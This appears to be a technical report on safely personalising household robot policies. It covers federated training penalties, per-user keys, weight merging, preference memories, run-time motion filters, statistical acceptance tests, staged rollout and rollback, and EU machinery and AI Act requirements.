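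The maker would have to assign shares to whole buildings, since robots in the same building affect each other. Suppose average delays vary between similar buildings with a standard deviation of 1 second. With five buildings where no robot hurries and five where all do, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1.5 seconds either way, usually narrow enough to detect a loss of 2 seconds. Thousands of extra meetings in the same ten buildings would barely narrow the interval.

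The test also has to last long enough for people to respond. The human drivers in the Ingolstadt simulation kept their old habits after the automated vehicles arrived, whereas real drivers might change their routes. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) warn in an earlier position paper, *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, that there are no accurate models of how people choose routes, and that training in real cities could disrupt traffic. A robot maker faces the same problem with pedestrians. If simulated pedestrians always step aside for a hurrying robot, the simulation will underestimate the delays in a real corridor.

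## How to limit and test a personal update

Fleet-wide trials take too long for an update that one robot learns overnight from its owner. A maker can instead limit in advance what the update may change and test the new policy before the robot uses it. The limits can apply to the policy's weights, its actions, its information about the user, or the commands that reach the motors.

### Penalties on changed weights

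FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, adds a penalty to each client's local training. In round t, client k minimises

F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²,

where F_k is the loss on the client's own data, w_t stands for the shared weights it received and μ sets the strength of the penalty. With μ = 0, the clients train as in FedAvg.

The penalty reduces client drift. In the earlier example of two homes whose best values were 0 and 10, FedAvg settled at 5, although the best shared value was 1. FedProx settles at 3.6 with μ = 1 and at 1.7 with μ = 9, which lowers the mean loss from 62.5 to 39 and 23.6, respectively. But a strong penalty slows training. Each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to the final value with μ = 1, but only 30% with μ = 9. This may be why FedProx scored below FedAvg in DECENT-VLA.

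Li, Sahu and colleagues report that FedProx raised test accuracy by 22 percentage points on average when clients differed greatly. Part of that gain may come from using slow devices' unfinished work, which FedAvg discards, rather than from the penalty. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) finds that even with the best penalty strength, FedProx has the same theoretical convergence rate as FedAvg.

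FedProx keeps each client's upload close to the latest shared weights, but it doesn't limit the total change over many rounds, because the shared weights move too. It still produces a single policy for everybody.

*Ditto* uses the same kind of penalty to train a personal policy with weights v_k:

minimise F_k(v_k) + (λ/2)‖v_k − w*‖²,

where w* stands for the weights of the best shared policy. With λ = 0, the client learns from its own data alone, and as λ grows, the personal policy approaches the shared one. Each client trains two models, a copy of the shared policy that goes back to the server and a personal policy that stays at home.

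The formula also limits how far the personal policy can move. The shared weights give a total of F_k(w*), so the best personal weights cannot have a higher total. If the loss is never negative, the distance from the shared weights is at most √(2F_k(w*)/λ). This limit is loosest for the owner whose demonstrations fit the shared policy worst. For example, it allows a larger change for an owner who wants knives point up than for one who wants cups a centimetre further left. Even a tight limit does not guarantee that the robot will still behave safely, because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

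*Ditto* protects its user from other clients. In a test on pictures of clothing, half the clients trained on randomly relabelled images. On the honest clients' data, the shared model then reached 85.5% accuracy, models trained alone 87.6%, and Ditto 93.7%. When half the clients instead inflated harmful updates so that these dominated the average, the shared model's accuracy fell to 27.5% and Ditto's to 87.3%, about the same as training alone. These results assume that clients can tell whether an attack is strong when they choose λ. Ditto does not similarly protect the fleet from the user, whose data still train the copy sent to the server.

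### Penalties on changed actions

A penalty can also apply directly to what the policy does. *FedKL* (Xie and Song, 2022) penalises the difference between the local policy's action probabilities and those of the shared policy. A second penalty limits how much the local policy changes in each step of training.

Their argument starts from a known result for a single robot. If π is the old policy and π′ the new one, then

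J(π′) − J(π) ≥ E[A(s, a)] − c E[TV(s)].

As before, A is the advantage and TV is the total variation distance; c is a constant. Both averages use the situations that the old policy reaches, which the robot can record before it runs the new one. The performance-difference lemma uses the situations that the new policy reaches, and the penalty accounts for this difference.

Xie and Song extend this result to a fleet. They prove that training on one client can raise the fleet's average score if a penalty limits the distance between the local and shared policies and the client's surroundings are similar enough to the rest of the fleet's. Their algorithm replaces total variation with KL divergence and makes several other approximations. The constant c includes the same factor 1/(1 − γ)² as the earlier limit on the change in J_G, so the formal guarantee again covers only tiny changes. In practice,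 someone has to tune the penalty's strength.

The evidence for penalising actions instead of weights is mixed. Xie and Song report that training was faster and more stable with FedKL than with FedAvg or FedProx on two standard reinforcement learning platforms. But on the simulated wheeled robots of Tun and colleagues, mean success was 66.9% with FedKL, 67.6% with FedProx and 68.7% with FedAvg, differences well within the variation between training runs. Both penalties seemed to help when one of the eight robots was defective, with success at 64.7% for FedProx, 60.8% for FedKL and 55.0% for FedAvg. These robots' policies output exact commands, not probabilities, so Tun and colleagues' version of FedKL penalised the squared difference between commands. *Ditto* reports that, on image data, a KL penalty for personal models was no better than the simpler penalty on weights.

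A robot can calculate this penalty only in situations for which it has data, so in a home without children the penalty does nothing to preserve the robot's behaviour around a child. The maker could fill that gap with its own recordings of hands in drawers and children near knives. The training program would run both policies on each recording and penalise any difference, without moving a robot. That would protect the behaviour in the recorded situations, and probably in similar ones.

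### A key for each user

PRoP, the method in which each user's key rescales signals inside the network, aims to preserve the robot's behaviour for anyone without the key. A small additional network turns the key into a list of factors δ. A layer that would normally compute f(Wz + b) from its inputs z then computes

f(W diag(δ) z + b),

so each input gets its own factor.

Training cannot cover every wrong key. Christie and colleagues estimate that one pass through all eight-character passwords would take more than 500 years, even at a billionth of a second per password. They instead train on a random sample of wrong keys, plus some that almost match the right one. The network learns to return to the general policy when the key is wrong, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for every wrong key. Training also changes the original weights, so leaving out the key doesn't restore the original network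 exactly. Switching off a LoRA add-on does restore it, though this wouldn't hide the owner's preferences from someone who has the add-on.

In a study with 12 participants, each person ordered a sandwich, and a robot arm learned to connect the order with that person's password. The arm then assembled sandwiches with the right key, a random key and a key that differed from the right one by one bit. PRoP matched orders to keys better on average than two other ways of giving a network the key, but its lead was not significant against both. It also revealed less about users' orders on average, significantly less than one of the alternatives. Christie and colleagues did not test whether a safety habit survives.

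One network can hold the preferences of only a limited number of users. In a test with handwritten digits, each user wanted the digits relabelled differently, and PRoP's performance was steady up to about 16 users, then declined. If the limit were similar for a robot, a family could share one network, but a care home with 40 residents might need several.

### Merging the old and new weights

A maker can also fine-tune the policy without restrictions and then undo part of the change. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

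θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after.

The robot keeps its original policy at α = 0 and uses the fine-tuned one at α = 1. Merging the two policies needs no further training, and the merged policy is no slower to run.

Yadav and colleagues tested merged policies on a real Franka arm with π0-FAST-DROID, a VLA trained on a large collection of robot recordings. The arm learned to wipe a whiteboard from 50 demonstrations and to put plates in a drying rack from 100. Other fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, had success rates of 70% to 80% in the setting used for the demonstrations, but averaged only 30% to 50% with different objects, backgrounds or camera angles. Under these changed conditions, merged policies reached more than 60% on the plates and nearly 80% on the whiteboard. This is encouraging for home users, whose belongings move from day to day.

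The scores include partial credit and each evaluation had only 10 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Yadav and colleagues chose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 using one changed scene and reported results for two others, which avoids picking the best result after the fact. They found that 0.5 usually worked well. In simulation, the policy could barely do the new task when α was too close to zero.

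The merged policies also did about as well as the original in 44 trials of general tasks. Yadav and colleagues call these 44 tasks, but their tables list 17 instructions with two or four trials each. A test this small could easily miss a loss of 10 points. Mixing old training data into the fine-tuning improved the merged policies further, and merging helped more when the original policy had trained on more data.

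Merging keeps the merged policy on a straight line between two known policies, but behaviour may not change smoothly along that line. At α = 0.5, a robot might keep half its caution around hands, all of it or none. Yadav and colleagues say they don't fully understand why merging helps. In homes, the main practical advantage of merging may be that a maker can try several values of α without asking the owner for another demonstration.

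### Preferences in a separate memory

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) keep separate notes for each user instead of changing the model's weights. When an instruction is ambiguous, their system, PAHF, searches the notes and, if it finds nothing relevant, asks the user. If the user later corrects its choice, it updates the notes.

Liang and colleagues' manipulation benchmark has 40 users simulated by language models and no physical robot. For each request, such as one for a favourite drink, GPT-4o has to pick the right object or the right place for it. They first had the system learn each user's preferences through questions and corrections, then tested it on 30 new situations per user without feedback. They then changed the preferences and repeated both steps.

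| Agent | Success with original preferences | Success with changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| PAHF, which does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the preferences changed, an agent that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Once the question-asking agent had a note about a preference, it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated information. Corrections solved most of that problem. PAHF's lead over the agent that learned only from corrections was within the margin of error in both tests, but asking first did prevent mistakes while the system was still learning.

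Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose preferences change K times over T requests, a share γ of the requests is ambiguous, and the system asks up to k questions about each of those, with m balanced answers per question. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of order

K + γT/m^k.

With 1,000 requests, three changes, 20% ambiguity and four answers per question, the expression equals 53 with one question and 15.5 with two. The formula assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after each change. Relying on such corrections is fine for drinks, but could be unacceptable for tasks with a knife, where even one mistake could be too many.

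A robot that learns by storing notes keeps its weights fixed, so this learning can't make it forget a skill. The notes could still make it more willing to carry out a dangerous request, as harmless memories did with language-model agents.

### Limits on the robot's movements

Run-time constraints apply after the policy has chosen an action. A filter checks each command a and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest command in the set U(s) that the rules allow in situation s:

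u = the member of U(s) with the smallest ‖u − a‖.

The rules can cap speed and force, or keep the arm out of part of the room. They hold for every policy, however it was trained, as long as local training can't change the filter that enforces them or the sensors' software.

Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, the filter takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the arm by 1 metre per second every second. The arm needs 0.6 seconds and 17.5 centimetres to stop. In that time, a hand moving towards it at 1 metre per second covers 60 centimetres, so the filter has to start reacting when the hand is about 78 centimetres away. If the arm moves at half the speed, 41 centimetres is enough. An owner who wants knives handed over faster therefore needs a larger clear space around the robot.

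This calculation guarantees a stop only if the robot detects the hand in time. If a pot hides the hand, the filter lets the arm continue. A stop can also be dangerous, for example when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil over somebody's foot. And a filter can prevent the robot from handing a knife to a toddler only if a learned model recognises both the toddler and the knife, and that model can make mistakes.

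### An acceptance rule

None of these limits shows whether a particular update is good enough to use. A maker can decide that with a rule that has three conditions:

1. The lower end of the 95% interval for the user's gain is above zero.
2. The upper end of the 95% interval for the loss on shared tasks is below a stated margin, such as 5 percentage points.
3. The robot passes a fixed number of safety trials without a failure.

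The earlier example, a rise from 40 to 45 successes in 50 attempts, does not meet the first condition because its interval includes zero. With 200 attempts per policy, the same success rates give an interval from about 3 to 17 points, so the update passes.

The second condition uses the upper end of the interval because a small test can make a harmful update look harmless. If both policies succeed in 45 of 50 attempts, the measured loss is zero, but the true loss could be as much as 12 percentage points. By the usual statistical convention, the maker needs about 565 attempts with each policy to show that the loss is below 5 percentage points when both have a true success rate of 90%.

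The maker should also choose shared tasks that cover the skills the owner still wants and those that other people in the home rely on. If a left-handed owner asked the robot to stop offering cups to people's right hands, the robot should not fail the test for having stopped.

For safety tests, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the failure rate could still be after a run of trials without a failure. If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate of about 1% is still possible at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if a hand enters the drawer once a week in each of 1,000 homes, the robots would fail about ten times a week.

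Repeated attempts weaken the test. A policy with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the maker retrains it four times without improving it and tests all five versions, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. A maker that retrains after a failure should find out what went wrong before testing again, and should report the failed versions.

The test should also check that the robot still does its job. Tun and colleagues tested policies trained alone among a grid of pillars in a simulated living room. The robot collided in only 1.7% of attempts but ran out of time in 75.7%. A robot that hardly moves will pass many safety tests, so a trial should count as a pass only if the robot finishes the chore or stops for a good reason.

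Strict conditions reject good updates too. Suppose an update deserves to pass, and each of the first two tests has an 80% chance of confirming it. If its true safety failure rate is 0.1%, it has a 74% chance of passing 300 safety trials. If the results are independent, the chance of meeting all three conditions is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.74, or 47%, so more than half of such updates would fail. The maker could improve those odds only with more trials or looser conditions.

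### The cost for 1,000 users

Testing one update in full takes 400 attempts to measure the gain, 1,130 to check the shared tasks and 300 to check safety. At three minutes each, the 1,830 attempts take 91.5 hours. One robot working day and night would need more than ten years to test one update for each of 1,000 users. The table shows how far a maker can reduce the number of real attempts.

| Test plan for 1,000 users | Attempts on real robots | Robot hours |
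|---|---|---|
| Test every update in full | 1,830,000 | 91,500 |
| Measure the shared policy on shared tasks once, with 5,000 attempts | 1,005,000 | 50,250 |
| Move shared-task and safety tests to simulation, with 50 real checks per user | 450,000 | 22,500 |
| Also measure the gain for only 100 randomly chosen users | 90,000 | 4,500 |

The maker needs to measure the shared policy only once. The result is precise enough that each personal policy then needs about 300 attempts on the shared tasks. This works only if the maker tests both policies in the same test kitchen and keeps the kitchen unchanged.

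Simulation saves more real testing, but one error in the simulator can affect the tests of all 1,000 users' policies. If simulated hands are easier to detect than real ones in dim light, every policy that fails to detect real hands in those conditions could pass. The 50 real checks per user would often miss the problem too, since no failures in 50 trials is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%. If the maker pooled the checks and found no failures in 50,000 real trials across all users, the average failure rate would probably be below 0.006%, although a single policy could still be much worse.

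The last plan saves time by measuring only the average gain. That may be acceptable for convenience, because an owner who dislikes an update can reject it. It is less suitable for safety, because the owner may not notice that the robot has lost a safe habit.

Staged release, in which a few homes receive updates before the rest, limits how many people a bad training method affects at first. Suppose updates from a new method fail in 1% of risky encounters, and each home has one such encounter a week. Ten homes would have only a 33% chance of revealing a failure within four weeks. A hundred homes would have a 95% chance within three weeks. The rule of three therefore applies to staged release as it does to tests with dummies, but the evidence would be about three real failures in customers' homes.

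Near misses provide evidence sooner than injuries do. If the run-time filter stops the arm in 20% of risky encounters under the new method and 10% under the old one, about 200 encounters with each method are enough to detect the difference. Two groups of 100 homes, one for each method, would supply these in two weeks, without injuries if the filter works.

Rollback limits how long a bad update stays in use. Storing one earlier LoRA add-on for each of 1,000 users takes 240 gigabytes, at 0.24 gigabytes each, compared with 7.24 terabytes for complete copies of π0.5. A robot could return to its previous add-on automatically when the filter intervenes unusually often. A maker could then reasonably relax the test for gain, but not the safety test, because restoring the old weights doesn't undo an injury. Rollback on one robot also doesn't remove what that robot has already contributed to the fleet's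 average. The server should therefore accept an update only after it has passed testing, and keep earlier versions of the shared policy.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, sets requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves after sale. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise from foreseeable changes in that behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must remain possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

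Run-time constraints and rollback match these requirements closely. A penalty on weights alone would not, because it doesn't define where the arm may go. However, the regulation may not cover a kitchen robot, because its exclusion for household appliances is unclear.

Under the regulation, someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected. Non-professional users who modify their own machine for their own use are exempt. A care home that trained its robots in a way the manufacturer had not planned would not be exempt, and might have to assess the robots' conformity itself if the training created a new hazard.

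The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with continued learning more directly. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A learned function for stopping near people might qualify, as under the machinery regulation.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning, or to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification or require a new assessment if the maker set them out at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That description could include an acceptance rule stating, for example, which weights may change, which tests each update must pass and when the robot returns to an earlier version. A vague statement that the robot learns from its owner would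 probably not be enough. Article 15 also requires makers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, which could matter for a care robot that learns from ratings of its own sessions.

In 2026, the EU postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) dates the amending law to July 27 and gives the new dates as August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products and December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems. A robot's AI duties may come from the AI Act itself or from the machinery regulation, depending on how the amended Act treats machinery, so a maker should check the consolidated text before relying on the 2028 date.
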